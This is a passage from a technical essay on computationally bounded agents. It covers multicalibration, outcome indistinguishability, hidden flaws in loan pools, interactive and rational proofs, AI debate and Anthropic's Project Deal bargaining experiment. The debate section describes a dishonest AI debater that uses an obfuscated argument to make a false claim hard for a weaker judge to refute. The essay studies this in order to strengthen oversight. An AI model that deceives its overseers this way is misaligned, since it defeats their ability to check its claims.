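This seems to conflict with the factoring test. Nature could secretly choose two large primes, reveal their product and then reveal the primes, all in polynomial time. If factoring is hard, an efficient ignorant forecaster would fail the test. The theorem therefore cannot apply to a Nature that keeps such secrets, but it fits one that calculates each round's probabilities, in polynomial time, from the outcomes so far. Such a Nature can list a number's factors only if it can work them out from what it has already revealed, and a program with enough extra time could repeat the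 calculation.

The results differ in whose computing power they limit.

| Result | Nature | Test | Ignorant forecaster | Does the forecaster pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandroni's theorem | Unlimited | Any finite test that passes the truth | Unlimited | Yes |
| Fortnow and Vohra, first test | Able to produce the troublesome sequence | Slightly slower than the forecaster | Fixed time limit | No |
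| Fortnow and Vohra, factoring test | Able to reveal factors of hard numbers | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | No, if factoring is hard |
| Chung and colleagues | Probabilities computable in polynomial time from past outcomes | Polynomial time | Polynomial time, with a limit that can depend on the test | Yes |

A buyer can therefore expose an efficient charlatan by asking about facts that an outsider cannot compute before they are revealed but that are easy to check afterward. The person who chose the primes could forecast their digits perfectly. An honest bounded agent would fail, as the charlatan would, for the same reason that it loses money on the factoring ticket.

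## Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability

A forecaster that always predicts 0.5 is calibrated on the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … because calibration pools all the rounds with the same forecast. Multicalibration also requires forecasts to be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection. *Multicalibration* (Hebert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2018) proposed it as a fairness standard, since a predictor can be calibrated for a whole population and still be badly wrong about a minority.

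Suppose a predictor gives each case i a probability p_i, and the true probability is p*_i, which may be 0 or 1. The predictor is multicalibrated, with tolerance α, if every group S in the collection and every forecast value v satisfy

| E[ p*_i given that i is in S and p_i = v ] − v | ≤ α

Among the members of S with forecast v, the fraction for which the event happens is within α of v. The definition ignores forecast values that very few members of a group receive. Groups can overlap, and the collection of groups can be huge, as long as a computer can quickly check whether something is a member of a given group.

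Multiaccuracy, a weaker standard, requires only that the average forecast in each group be within α of the average outcome. For example, if every true probability is 0.5, a predictor that forecasts 0 or 1 with equal probability is multiaccurate, because its average forecast is about right in every large group. Multicalibration rules out this predictor, which would let a bettor who sees the forecasts gain an average of 0.50 per ticket by buying at 0 and selling at 1.

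### Correcting one bias at a time

A simple loop produces a multicalibrated predictor:

1. Forecast 0.5 for every case.
2. Look for a group and a forecast value where the outcomes differ from the forecast by more than α on average.
3. If there is one, change the forecast for those cases to the observed frequency and go back to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

For example, suppose a hospital predicts which patients will need readmission, and its groups are smokers, patients over 60, and everyone. A quarter of the patients are nonsmokers aged 60 or under (true readmission rate 0.2), a quarter are smokers aged 60 or under (0.6), a quarter are nonsmokers over 60 (0.4), and a quarter are smokers over 60 (0.8). The last column of the table shows the average squared gap between the forecasts and these rates, which starts at 0.05.

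| Group corrected | Old forecast | New forecast | Squared gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.0300 |
| Over 60 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.0275 |
| Over 60 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.0250 |
| Everyone | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.0025 |
| Everyone | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 |

Correcting one group can create a bias in another, but removing a bias of b from a share w of all cases always lowers the squared gap by b² × w. The gap is at most 0.25 at the start and can't go below 0, so the loop must stop. If the tolerance is 0.1 and the loop ignores slices smaller than a thousandth of the population, it makes at most 25,000 corrections.

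### Adding the group "even rounds"

The same loop removes the bettor's profit of 0.50 per round on the alternating sequence. Given the groups "all rounds" and "even rounds", it first finds that the even rounds have a forecast of 0.5 but an outcome of 1, so it changes those forecasts to 1. Only the odd rounds still have a forecast of 0.5, and their outcome is always 0, so the loop changes their forecasts to 0.

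A forecaster that has to announce its probabilities before seeing the outcomes can't correct them afterwards. In this online setting, the error for a group g over T rounds is

Σ_v | Σ_(t: p_t = v) g_t × (p_t − y_t) |

where y_t is the outcome and g_t is 1 if round t belongs to the group and 0 if not. The multicalibration error is the error for the worst group.

For even and odd rounds, it is enough to run a separate calibrated forecaster on each set. The outcome on even rounds is always 1, so the bettor buys each ticket at p_t and gains 1 − p_t. These gains are never negative, so they cannot cancel out, and their total equals the forecaster's calibration error on those rounds. Hart's bound on this error is about 6,300 for 500,000 rounds, so over a million rounds the bettor can expect to win at most about 12,600 from the two forecasters, instead of 500,000.

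With more groups, this method needs a forecaster for every combination of groups that can occur together, which means up to 1,024 forecasters for ten groups. Other methods handle large collections of groups better, with an error bound of order T^(2/3) × √(log of the number of groups), ignoring smaller factors. Going from a thousand groups to a million raises that bound by only about 40 percent.

### The best possible online rate

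In January 2026, *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* proved that T^(2/3) is the best possible error rate for online multicalibration, up to logarithmic factors. Ordinary calibration can do slightly better, because a forecaster can deliberately shift its forecasts to cancel past errors. The proof uses groups for which these shifts increase the multicalibration error.

In each round, the forecaster sees a signal that reveals the true probability of rain, between 1/4 and 3/4. Over T rounds, about T^(1/3) different signals appear in rotation. With a million rounds, about 100 signals appear 10,000 times each. If the forecaster always announces the true probability, chance alone makes the number of rainy days for each signal differ from the expected number by about 40 on average. Over all the signals, these gaps add up to about 4,000.

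To prevent the forecaster from cancelling this noise, the proof groups forecasts as clearly too high, clearly too low, or close to the truth. Shaded forecasts fall into the first two groups, where the errors tend to have the same sign and so add up. Honest forecasts fall into the third, where the noise remains.

These groups depend on the forecasts themselves. If groups can depend only on outside information, such as whether the round number is even, the rate for a fixed number of groups is no worse than for ordinary calibration. But the T^(2/3) limit applies again if the number of groups can grow like (log T)³.

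### Telling real outcomes from simulated ones

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, replace groups with distinguishers. A distinguisher A receives a case i and an outcome, and outputs 1 (accept) or 0 (reject). The outcome is either the real one, o*, or a simulated one, õ, which is 1 with probability p_i. The predictor is outcome indistinguishable for a class of distinguishers if every A in the class satisfies

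| Pr[ A(i, o*) = 1 ] − Pr[ A(i, õ) = 1 ] | ≤ ε

The left-hand side is the distinguisher's advantage.

Dwork and colleagues give the example of a medical board that audits a program for predicting five-year survival. The board receives patient files with either real or simulated outcomes, and its access to the program can have four levels:

1. **No access:** the board sees only the files and outcomes.
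2. **Sample access:** it also sees the program's forecast for each patient in the files.
3. **Oracle access:** it can ask for the program's forecast for any other patient, real or invented.
4. **Code access:** it can read the program itself.

A distinguisher might check whether survival rates are higher at one hospital than at another. The predictor only has to make each result about as likely with simulated outcomes as with real ones. Neither result counts as correct, whereas the forecasting tests in Sandroni's theorem have to pass a forecaster who gives the true probabilities.

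The first level is equivalent to multiaccuracy and the second to multicalibration, although the tolerances differ. Each group corresponds to a distinguisher that accepts when the case is in the group and the outcome is 1. Its advantage is the group's share of all cases multiplied by the gap between the group's average forecast and average outcome. If smokers make up 20 percent of patients and their forecasts are 0.05 too low on average, the advantage is 0.01.

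In the other direction, each distinguisher defines two groups, the cases where it would accept a 1 and the cases where it would accept a 0. If the average forecast is within ε/2 of the average outcome in both groups, the distinguisher's advantage is at most ε. At the second level, the same argument applies separately to each set of cases that share a forecast value.

The conversion requires a very small ε when groups are small. Dwork and colleagues' theorem requires an ε of 0.0001 to guarantee multicalibration with a tolerance of 0.1 for groups as small as 10 percent of the population, when there are ten possible forecast values.

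### Distinguishers as bettors

Outcome indistinguishability also limits what a bettor can win. Suppose the agent quotes p_i as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the outcome is 1. For each case, a bettor buys b(i) tickets, where b(i) is between −1 and 1 and a negative number means a sale. At the second level, b(i) can also depend on the price. The bettor's expected profit per ticket offered is

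E[ b(i) × (o* − p_i) ]

If the outcomes were simulated, the expected profit would be 0, because the quoted price would be the true probability. Any expected profit therefore means that real and simulated outcomes differ.

To turn the bettor into a distinguisher, let A accept a 1 with probability (1 + b(i))/2 and a 0 with probability (1 − b(i))/2. If the bettor buys a whole ticket, for example, A always accepts a 1 and never accepts a 0. Dwork and colleagues show that, apart from its sign, the advantage of any distinguisher is

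E[ (p*_i − p_i) × (A(i, 1) − A(i, 0)) ]

where A(i, 1) and A(i, 0) are the probabilities that A accepts each outcome. Here their difference is b(i), so the advantage equals the bettor's expected profit. If A belongs to the class, the bettor can expect to win at most ε per ticket offered. With ε = 0.01, that is at most 100 on 10,000 tickets.

Conversely, a bettor can use any distinguisher whose advantage exceeds ε in absolute value to make an expected profit above ε, by betting A(i, 1) − A(i, 0) on each case, or the opposite if the advantage is negative.

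A logical inductor may take extremely long to learn, but its total loss to a trader within its computing limit stays bounded. An outcome-indistinguishable predictor has a bound that holds from the first ticket, though it can keep losing up to ε on each one.

This bound is an average over all tickets, including the ones the bettor declines. With ε = 0.01, a bettor who trades only 2 percent of the tickets could win 0.50 on each. Multicalibration protects better if the collection includes the group the bettor targets, because its tolerance applies within each group. The bound also assumes that cases come from a fixed distribution, so a counterparty that chooses which cases the agent must price could win more than the bound allows.

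### The price of protection

Dwork and colleagues build their predictor with a loop like the one for multicalibration. In betting terms, the agent starts by pricing every ticket at 0.5. In each round, it looks for a bettor whose expected profit per ticket, Δ, is above ε. It then changes each price by b(i) × Δ/2, which raises the price where the bettor buys and lowers it where the bettor sells, and keeps the result between 0 and 1. Each round of changes lowers the average squared gap between the prices and the true probabilities by at least 3ε²/4. This average starts at no more than 0.25, so the loop ends after at most 1/(3ε²) rounds of changes, or 133 for ε = 0.05.

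The finished predictor must contain every distinguisher it learned from. Dwork and colleagues measure its size by counting the logic gates in its circuit. If each distinguisher has at most s gates, each change at the first two levels adds two copies of a distinguisher and a little arithmetic. The total size is of order s/ε², however complicated the real process is.

At the third level, distinguishers can query the predictor. If a distinguisher makes q queries, each copy of that distinguisher must contain q copies of the current predictor, so every change multiplies the predictor's size by about 2q + 1. With q = 10 and ε = 0.1, the loop may make 33 changes, which would multiply the size by more than 10^43.

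| Level | Sufficient size of the predictor |
|---|---|
| No access or sample access | Order of s/ε² |
| Oracle access, with q queries | s × q^O(1/ε²) |
| Code access, for distinguishers polynomial in the length of the code | s^(2^O(1/ε²)) |

In the last row, s is the part of the distinguisher's size that does not depend on the length of the code. Protection requires a much smaller predictor when the counterparty can process only a small part of the code. If the number of extra gates grows like the square root of the code's length, a predictor of size on the order of s/ε⁴ is enough.

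These figures cover only the finished predictor and exclude the work of finding it. For an arbitrary class of distinguishers, the agent may have to try them one by one at every step. The data it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of distinguishers.

### Why queries make protection so expensive

Dwork and colleagues show that some of this computation is unavoidable if certain problems, such as counting cliques, are as hard as they appear. In a network of n people, a k-clique is a set of k people who all know each other. Researchers believe the time needed to count k-cliques grows like n raised to a power proportional to k.

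The proof asks the predictor about cliques of several sizes. To check an answer about 5-cliques, a distinguisher takes each person in turn and asks the predictor how many 4-cliques there are among that person's acquaintances. Adding up the replies counts each 5-clique five times, so the distinguisher divides by five. This is cheap, and it gives the right answer if the predictor is right about 4-cliques. Another distinguisher checks that in the same way, by asking about triangles. (The actual proof uses yes-or-no questions based on these counts, and it allows for occasional mistakes.)

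The predictor therefore has to count the largest cliques correctly, even though every distinguisher runs in about n³ time. For cliques of up to k people, the proof sets ε to about 1/(100k), and the predictor's running time has to grow like n raised to a power proportional to k. So no fixed polynomial in the distinguishers' running time and 1/ε is enough time for the predictor.

A second result needs only the weaker assumption that efficient randomised programs cannot solve every problem in PSPACE. Under this assumption, there is a real process and a set of polynomial-time distinguishers that no polynomial-time predictor can satisfy when ε shrinks polynomially with the input length. But simulating this process may take exponential time. Both results also apply to code access, because a counterparty with the code can run its own queries.

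A counterparty that can read an agent's code can therefore run a copy of the agent on related cases and use the answers to find mistakes in the price on offer. An agent that releases its code, or answers unlimited queries, may not have enough computing power to protect itself even against counterparties that compute much less than it does. If it keeps its code private and quotes prices only for the tickets on sale, the second-level guarantee is enough, and that guarantee takes less computation.

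The timing of the queries also matters. Dwork and colleagues consider a counterparty that can study the predictor for as long as it likes, but must stop before seeing the case and can keep only a short set of notes. This counterparty is no more dangerous than one with sample access, because the agent can guard against every possible set of notes without a larger predictor. An agent could therefore answer queries between trades but refuse them while an offer is open.

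### Small predictors that withstand larger distinguishers

The predictors in the constructions above are larger than the distinguishers they fool, but *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) shows that this is not always necessary. For every rule that assigns a yes-or-no outcome to each input, there is a predictor of some size s whose simulated outcomes no distinguisher of size up to s^100 can tell from the real ones with an advantage above 0.1. The paper calls this predictor a supersimulator.

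For any size s fixed in advance, some outcomes have no such predictor. Dwork and Tankala avoid this problem by letting s depend on the outcomes. The possible sizes form a sequence, each roughly the hundredth power of the one before. At each size, either every distinguisher up to the next size fails against the current predictor, or one succeeds and provides a correction that lowers the squared gap. With ε = 0.1, at most 33 corrections are possible, so the predictor must succeed at some size in the sequence.

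The rungs soon become enormous. For n-bit inputs, the theorem guarantees only that s is at most about n^(10^300). To find out which rung works, an agent would also have to search for distinguishers far larger than itself. The result is therefore important for theory but does not give an agent a practical defence. It was already implicit in the 2020 result on code access, where a distinguisher has to be larger than the predictor to read all of it.

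Dwork and Tankala also reduce the computation needed for a related task, working out how well a bounded distinguisher can tell two random processes apart from k samples. An earlier method replaces each process with a stand-in that bounded distinguishers can't tell from the original. The difference between the stand-ins is easier to analyse, and it shows roughly how well a bounded distinguisher can tell the original processes apart.

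The earlier method used multicalibration to build the stand-ins. Its estimate was loose because part of it applied only to distinguishers larger than the original ones by a factor of about k/ε⁶. Dwork and Tankala instead use calibrated multiaccuracy, which requires correct averages in every group but calibration only over the whole population. This reduces the factor to about k/ε². At ε = 0.01, the new factor is about 100 million times smaller than the old one, although both methods have a further polynomial term.

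### The hidden-set bettor

All these guarantees fail against a bettor outside the class they cover. Dwork and colleagues describe a world where the outcome is certain to be 1 for half of the cases and certain to be 0 for the rest, but no efficient program does noticeably better than chance at guessing which half a case belongs to. A forecast of 0.5 for every case is then outcome indistinguishable for all efficient distinguishers. A stronger bettor who can tell the two halves apart buys when the outcome will be 1 and sells when it will be 0, winning 0.50 on every ticket.

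The agent cannot improve on 0.5 with any forecast it can compute. Its squared error on a case with outcome o and forecast p is

(o − p)² = 1/4 − 2(o − 1/2)(p − 1/2) + (p − 1/2)²

The middle term averages about zero, because otherwise the forecast would help guess the outcome. The last term is never negative, so moving away from 0.5 can only add to the average error. It also does not reduce the bettor's winnings, which still average about 0.50 per ticket. The factoring ticket is an example if no efficient program can guess the last digit of the smaller prime better than chance.

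Dwork and colleagues point out that if the agent later gets more information or computing power, it can improve its current forecasts by continuing the loop with a larger class of distinguishers. The limit of 1/(3ε²) changes covers the old and new corrections together, so after at most that many, no distinguisher of any size has an advantage above ε. But the agent must run the distinguisher that exposed an error to correct it, so an agent that cannot factor cannot copy the factoring bettor's strategy, even after losing many tickets.

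## Hidden flaws in what is traded, and proofs a weaker party can check

The hidden-set bettor profits from cases that an agent cannot tell apart. A seller can create such cases deliberately by giving a product a flaw that buyers would need enormous computing power to find. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) gives an extreme example. A contract contains a 1,000-digit number and pays out if next January's unemployment rate, rounded to a whole number, is the last digit of one of the number's factors. The seller made the number by multiplying the factors, so it can price the contract, but buyers cannot.

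Nobody trades contracts like that, but Arora and colleagues show that a seller can also hide flaws in collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which pool many loans and divide the income among investors.

### A booby trap in a pool of loans

Pooling loans normally protects buyers from a seller who knows more than they do. Some loans are "lemons" that borrowers will never repay, and only the seller knows which ones. A buyer of a single loan might get a lemon, but a large pool with a few lemons still yields about as much as expected.

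Suppose a bank has 100,000 loans in 1,000 classes of 100, grouped by region and credit score. An ordinary loan has a 50% chance of paying 1 and otherwise pays nothing. In 60 of the classes, every loan is a lemon. The bank creates 1,000 derivatives, each based on 100 loans from different classes. A derivative pays 35 if at least 35 of its loans pay, and nothing otherwise. Without lemons, about 50 of each derivative's loans would pay, and fewer than one derivative in 1,000 would fail.

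| How the bank sells the loans | Derivatives expected to fail | Buyers' expected loss from the lemons |
|---|---|---|
| Directly, without derivatives | – | 3,000 |
| Six lemons in every pool | 5 | 140 |
| Forty lemons in each of 150 pools | 132 | 4,600 |

The derivatives remove most of the loss if the bank spreads the lemons evenly. But if it concentrates them, it creates what Arora and colleagues call a booby trap, and buyers lose more than if they had bought the loans directly. Only about 30 loans pay in a pool with 40 lemons, so the derivative usually pays nothing and the bank keeps the income from those 30.

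### Why buyers cannot find the trap

Buyers can see which loan classes are in each pool, but not which classes are lemons. They can draw this information as a network that links each derivative to its classes. A booby trap is a planted dense subgraph in this network, a group of derivatives and classes with unusually many links between them. Such groups almost never arise by chance, so a buyer with unlimited computing power could check every set of 60 classes and reject the portfolio if one looked suspicious. There are about 10^97 such sets, far too many for a real buyer to check.

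In a portfolio this small, counting how often each pair of classes shares a pool would expose the trap, because two lemon classes appear together in about 66 pools, compared with about 10 for an ordinary pair. In much larger portfolios, the seller can make the trap sparse enough to escape this test and the other known ones. Arora and colleagues assume that no polynomial-time method can then tell a tampered portfolio from a random one.

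Under this assumption, the possible loss depends on the number of loan classes N, the number of derivatives M and the number of loans in each pool D. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, honest pooling multiplies the loss from direct sale by N/(M√D), and the largest hidden trap multiplies it by √(N/M). With 100 loan classes per derivative and a million loans in each pool, honest pooling cuts the loss from direct sale to a tenth, while the largest trap increases it tenfold.

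Most real CDOs are less fragile because they do not stop paying all at once. When too many loans default, the buyer loses only the shortfall, so a trap can never cost more than the lemons themselves. In the same example, honest pooling would cut the loss to about 0.01 percent of its original size, while a trap would leave it at about 1 percent. Traps can do much more damage in products built from other CDOs, wiping out almost the entire payout if those products also pay all or nothing.

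Buyers who suspect a trap offer less, which hurts honest sellers too. In one of Arora and colleagues' examples, a seller of loans needs cash, so it values any asset it keeps at only 90 percent of its worth. If it sells the loans directly, buyers' distrust costs it 6.2 percent of their maximum value. Selling derivatives instead lowers this loss to 2.3 percent if buyers have unlimited computing power, but raises it to 8.5 percent if they cannot rule out a trap. Selling nothing would cost 9 percent.

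### Objections and safer contracts

In the comments on Princeton CITP's *Intractability of Financial Derivatives*, Keith Irwin objected that real portfolios might be small enough to check, and that a buyer might need only an approximate price. Boaz Barak, a co-author of the paper, conceded that they had not studied actual derivatives, but he expected real products to be harder to analyse than their simple model. He also noted that their hardness assumption covers typical portfolios as well as the worst cases. The assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP, and *Complex Financial Products*, a commentary on the paper, notes that it could be false.

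Once loans start to default, buyers in the simple model can identify the lemon classes because every loan in them defaults, and the trap becomes obvious. But if lemon classes only default more often than others, the trap may stay hidden even after the defaults. Arora and colleagues have only partial proofs of this.

A seller could avoid suspicion by using random numbers from a trusted public source to assign loans to pools. This is harder if the pools must also meet other requirements, such as a balance between regions.

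Another approach is to change the payout rule. A rule that counts defaults is easy to manipulate because a number of lemons proportional to √D is enough to change the result. A contract could instead pay whenever the number of defaults is odd. As long as one ordinary loan remains in the pool, the chance of payment is still exactly one half. But buyers are unlikely to want a contract that can gain value when another borrower defaults.

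A more natural rule divides the loans into groups of three, takes the majority result in each group, then groups those results in threes and repeats until one result is left. Under this rule, an extra default can never help the buyer. To control the outcome, the seller needs a number of lemons proportional to about D^0.63. Planting that many lemons can be detected after the defaults, so the contract can include a penalty for it.

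### Claims that are easy to check

A bounded agent can also refuse to rely on any claim it cannot check. For example, an agent that cannot factor a large number can safely buy the factors from one that can, by multiplying them and paying only if the product equals that number. It does not need to trust the seller or know how the seller found them.

Mathematicians divide the work in the same way when an AI system writes a proof for a proof checker such as Lean. Finding the proof may take far more computation than the reader has available. But the finished proof includes every step, and a small program called the kernel checks that each one follows from the axioms and earlier steps. People can therefore rely on proofs that they could not have found or even followed.

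The reader still has to trust the kernel and understand the theorem's statement. If a definition in that statement is subtly wrong, the prover may have proved something easier than the reader thinks.

This approach needs a proof short enough to check. An honest CDO seller has none to offer, because computer scientists know of no short, general way to prove that a network has no dense subgraph.

### Interactive proofs

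A prover can sometimes convince a verifier by answering unpredictable questions, even when the claim has no known short proof. One basic method lets the verifier check a long sum without adding up its terms. Suppose the prover claims that the values of g(x, y) = 2xy + x + 3y add up to 10 over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1.

1. The prover adds g(x, 0) and g(x, 1) and sends the result, 4x + 3. The verifier checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 3 and 7, add up to 10.
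2. The verifier picks a random number for x, such as 5. The prover's formula gives 23.
3. The prover sends a formula for g(5, y), which is 13y + 5. The verifier checks that its values at y = 0 and y = 1, which are 5 and 18, add up to 23.
4. The verifier picks a random number for y, such as 8. The formula gives 109, and the verifier confirms that g(5, 8) is 109.

A prover that claimed a total of 11 would have to send a false formula in the first step, such as 5x + 3. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if the verifier chooses x at random from a million numbers, the false formula has at most a one-in-a-million chance of giving the right value. If it gives a wrong value, the prover has to defend another false claim in the next round.

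With 30 variables, the sum has more than a billion terms, but the verifier needs only 30 rounds and calculates g once. If g is linear in each variable, the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most 30 in a million.

*Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2015) notes that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof. Fortnow and Vohra's PSPACE test for forecasters relies on this fact. An honest CDO seller could therefore prove in principle that its portfolio contains no trap, but the known protocols would require the seller to do an infeasible amount of computation.

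In 2008, Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum designed an interactive proof for computations that a prover can feasibly carry out. Their proof divides the computation into layers of simple operations. The verifier starts from the claimed answer and uses sum checks to reduce a claim about each layer to a claim about the layer before it. The last claim is about the input, which the verifier can check itself.

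The prover runs in polynomial time. For an input of length n and a computation with d layers, the verifier's time grows like n + d, ignoring logarithmic factors. So the verifier saves the most time when the computation has few layers because many operations can run in parallel. The layers must also have a regular structure that the verifier can work out quickly.

The proof works even against a cheating prover with unlimited computing power, as long as the verifier keeps each random number secret until the prover has committed to its formula.

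### Paying for the truth

Rational proofs, which Pablo Azar and Silvio Micali introduced in 2012, pay the prover in a way that makes the truth its most profitable answer. Suppose an agent wants to know what share of a million possible inputs make a program output 1. The prover reports a share p. The agent runs the program on one random input, gets an output o of 0 or 1, and pays the prover

1 − (o − p)²

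If the true share is 0.30, the prover's expected payment is 0.79 if it reports 0.30 and 0.75 if it reports 0.50. A report that is off by e lowers the expected payment by e². The agent gets the right answer after running the program once, if the prover can calculate the share and acts to maximise its expected payment.

The penalty for small errors can be tiny. A prover that miscounts by one input in a million loses only a trillionth of a unit on average, so it may estimate to save effort. In *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees*, Chen, McCauley and Singh (2018) design protocols with larger penalties, including some where every wrong answer costs the prover at least a fixed amount.

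Azar and Micali showed that rational proofs with one prover cover the same problems as ordinary interactive proofs but can be simpler. However, they assume that the prover tries to maximize its payment for the proof. If it can earn more by trading against a misinformed agent than it loses in payment, it will lie.

### Debate and obfuscated arguments

Many claims, such as that a large program does what its buyer wants, are too complex or informal for these methods. AI debate is a proposed way to judge such claims, in which two strong AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a weaker judge. One debater breaks its argument into smaller claims, and the other picks one to challenge. They repeat this until they reach a dispute small enough for the judge to settle, for example, one over what a single line of code does.

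*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses a weakness in debate called the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose a debater falsely claims that the product of two huge primes is prime. To support this claim, it divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. A fast test shows both debaters that the number is not prime, so they know at least one of the ten claims is false. But neither can tell which without factoring the number, so the honest debater will probably challenge a true claim and lose.

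In prover-estimator debate, the honest side does not have to find the flaw. The prover, Alice, makes the argument, and the estimator, Bob, says how likely its parts are to be true:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. Alice breaks her argument into a few subclaims, and Bob gives probabilities for every combination of them being true or false.
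3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They break down that subclaim in the same way, and continue until the judge can settle the last one.

Alice gains if Bob's later estimates, or the judge's decision, show that she was right about the direction of his error, and loses if she was wrong. She also gets an initial reward based on how well her answer agrees with Bob's first estimate.

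In the example, suppose only one range contains a factor. Bob can say that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, which gives each claim a probability of 0.9. If Alice picks one and says 0.9 is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so she gains nothing on average. She can profit only if she knows more than Bob about where the factor is.

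Bob's estimates can be inaccurate as long as they are outcome indistinguishable from the truth for Alice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that he can produce such estimates by repeatedly running Alice's strategy and correcting the errors this reveals.

### Stability and the debate theorem

Bob can also reject correct arguments by casting a little doubt on many subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an honest argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, however the errors are correlated.

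Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Reversing a quarter of these favorable studies would remove the majority, so the argument that most studies support the drug has a ρ of 4. But if an argument has 100 steps that must all be right, ρ is 100, and a 1 percent chance of error in each step could be enough to make the conclusion certainly wrong.

For a debate with d levels of subclaims, the theorem has two parts:

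- **An honest prover can win.** If Alice can answer every subclaim in a stable argument, she has a strategy with an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any Bob. This holds for all but a small share of questions if her knowledge and the argument's stability also fail only rarely.
- **A dishonest prover gains little.** For every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who limits her expected payoff to her share of correct answers multiplied by 1/ρ^(d+1), plus a small error η. This holds even if her arguments are unstable or obfuscated.

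With these payoffs, a prover that is right half of the time can earn only about half as much as one that is always right, so training on them rewards correct answers. But if every correct argument that Alice can find is unstable, the debate may reject the truth. The July 2026 version of the proof corrects an error in an earlier version's definition of stability.

Bob may need a very large amount of computation. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, the honest payoff may be as low as 1/4,096, and η has to be even smaller. Bob's computation grows like 1/η², which is about 1.7 billion if η is a tenth of that payoff. It also grows like q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level, so q must stay small.

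A weak agent cannot play Bob's role, because Bob needs more computing power than Alice. It can only be the judge, and it needs a second strong system that has an incentive to expose the first.

### Advice that an opponent can read

An agent that gets trustworthy advice may still have to share it with an opponent. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, October 2026) considers an AI with unlimited computing power that gives public advice on a zero-sum game between a defender and an attacker. Both players know the payoffs but have limited computing power, and the attacker has at least as much as the defender.

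In the following game, the defender guards one of two sites. The table shows the defender's payoffs.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Guard A | 0 | −1 |
| Guard B | −3 | 0 |

The AI advises the defender to guard A with probability 3/4, which limits the defender's average loss to 0.75 whichever site the attacker chooses. The attacker can use this advice to find its own best strategy. Since the defender should sometimes guard A and sometimes guard B, the attacker looks for a probability q of attacking A that makes the defender's average loss the same either way. The defender loses 1 − q on average when guarding A and 3q when guarding B, so q is 1/4.

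Anyone could solve this game without help. In a game with thousands of actions, the hard part is finding which ones to use. The defender's strategy reveals them, so the attacker then only has to solve a set of linear equations.

Mattsson and colleagues prove that any public advice that lets the defender compute its safe strategy in every game also lets the attacker compute its own in every game. The theorem assumes that the attacker can solve linear equations and that the games lack certain ties, which is true of almost all payoff tables. The result matters only if finding a strategy from scratch is harder than solving linear equations. Computer scientists believe it is harder, in the sense that adding parallel processors speeds it up much less, but they have not proved this.

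The defender can still secure its security value, but it loses the chance to profit from the attacker's mistakes.

Mattsson and colleagues suggest screening users or encrypting the advice so that only the defender can read it. When the AI has information about the world that the players lack, it can also choose what to reveal. In one example with four equally likely situations, knowing the situation helps only the defender in two and only the attacker in the other two. Revealing everything leaves the defender's average payoff at 1/2, but revealing the situation only when this helps the defender raises it to 3/4.

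Outside zero-sum games, even private advice can hurt the defender. In another example, the defender can guess a hidden fact or decline to guess. Without advice, the defender declines and the attacker responds with a mild move, which gives the defender a payoff of 3. If the attacker knows an AI will tell the defender the answer, it expects a correct guess and switches to a harsher move. The defender then guesses correctly but gets only 2.

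## What happens when stronger and weaker AI models bargain

Researchers have had language models negotiate with one another and measured what a stronger model gains against a weaker one. In most of these experiments, the seller has a private cost and the buyer a private budget. Any price between the two leaves both sides better off than no deal, so the stronger model can get a better price without causing the weaker one an outright loss.

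A model can be stronger in different ways. General capability is how well a model does across many tasks, which depends on its size, data and training. Run-time computation is how much it calculates during the negotiation, usually by writing out its reasoning before each message. Task training is practice at negotiating, which a developer pays for in advance.

Differences in run-time computation give the most direct evidence of what happens when one agent out-computes another. If two copies of the same model bargain and one reasons for longer, they have the same knowledge and differ only in how much they work out. Training a model for a task also takes computing power, but the developer uses it before the parties meet, as with the programs that learned to beat KataGo. Models that differ in general capability also differ in knowledge and habits, so comparing them cannot show that computation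 made the difference.

### Claude agents trading for Anthropic's staff

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market the company set up in its San Francisco office in December 2025, where AI agents bought and sold employees' belongings. Claude interviewed 69 volunteers about what they wanted to sell and buy and at what prices. Each volunteer got $100 to spend. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging platform without consulting the volunteers.

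Four versions of the market ran in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus versions was real, and its participants later exchanged the goods. The agents in that version struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

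Anthropic compared prices for the same item across the four versions. Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. These differences are large relative to the median sale price of $12. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and for $38 when Haiku did. In the mixed markets, participants also completed about two more deals when Opus represented them.

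Participants were assigned models at random, which makes the comparison fairly strong. But the agents chose their own trading partners, so the price estimates may be too high if Opus was better at finding good opportunities. The participants were also volunteers from one company, and the market was not especially competitive.

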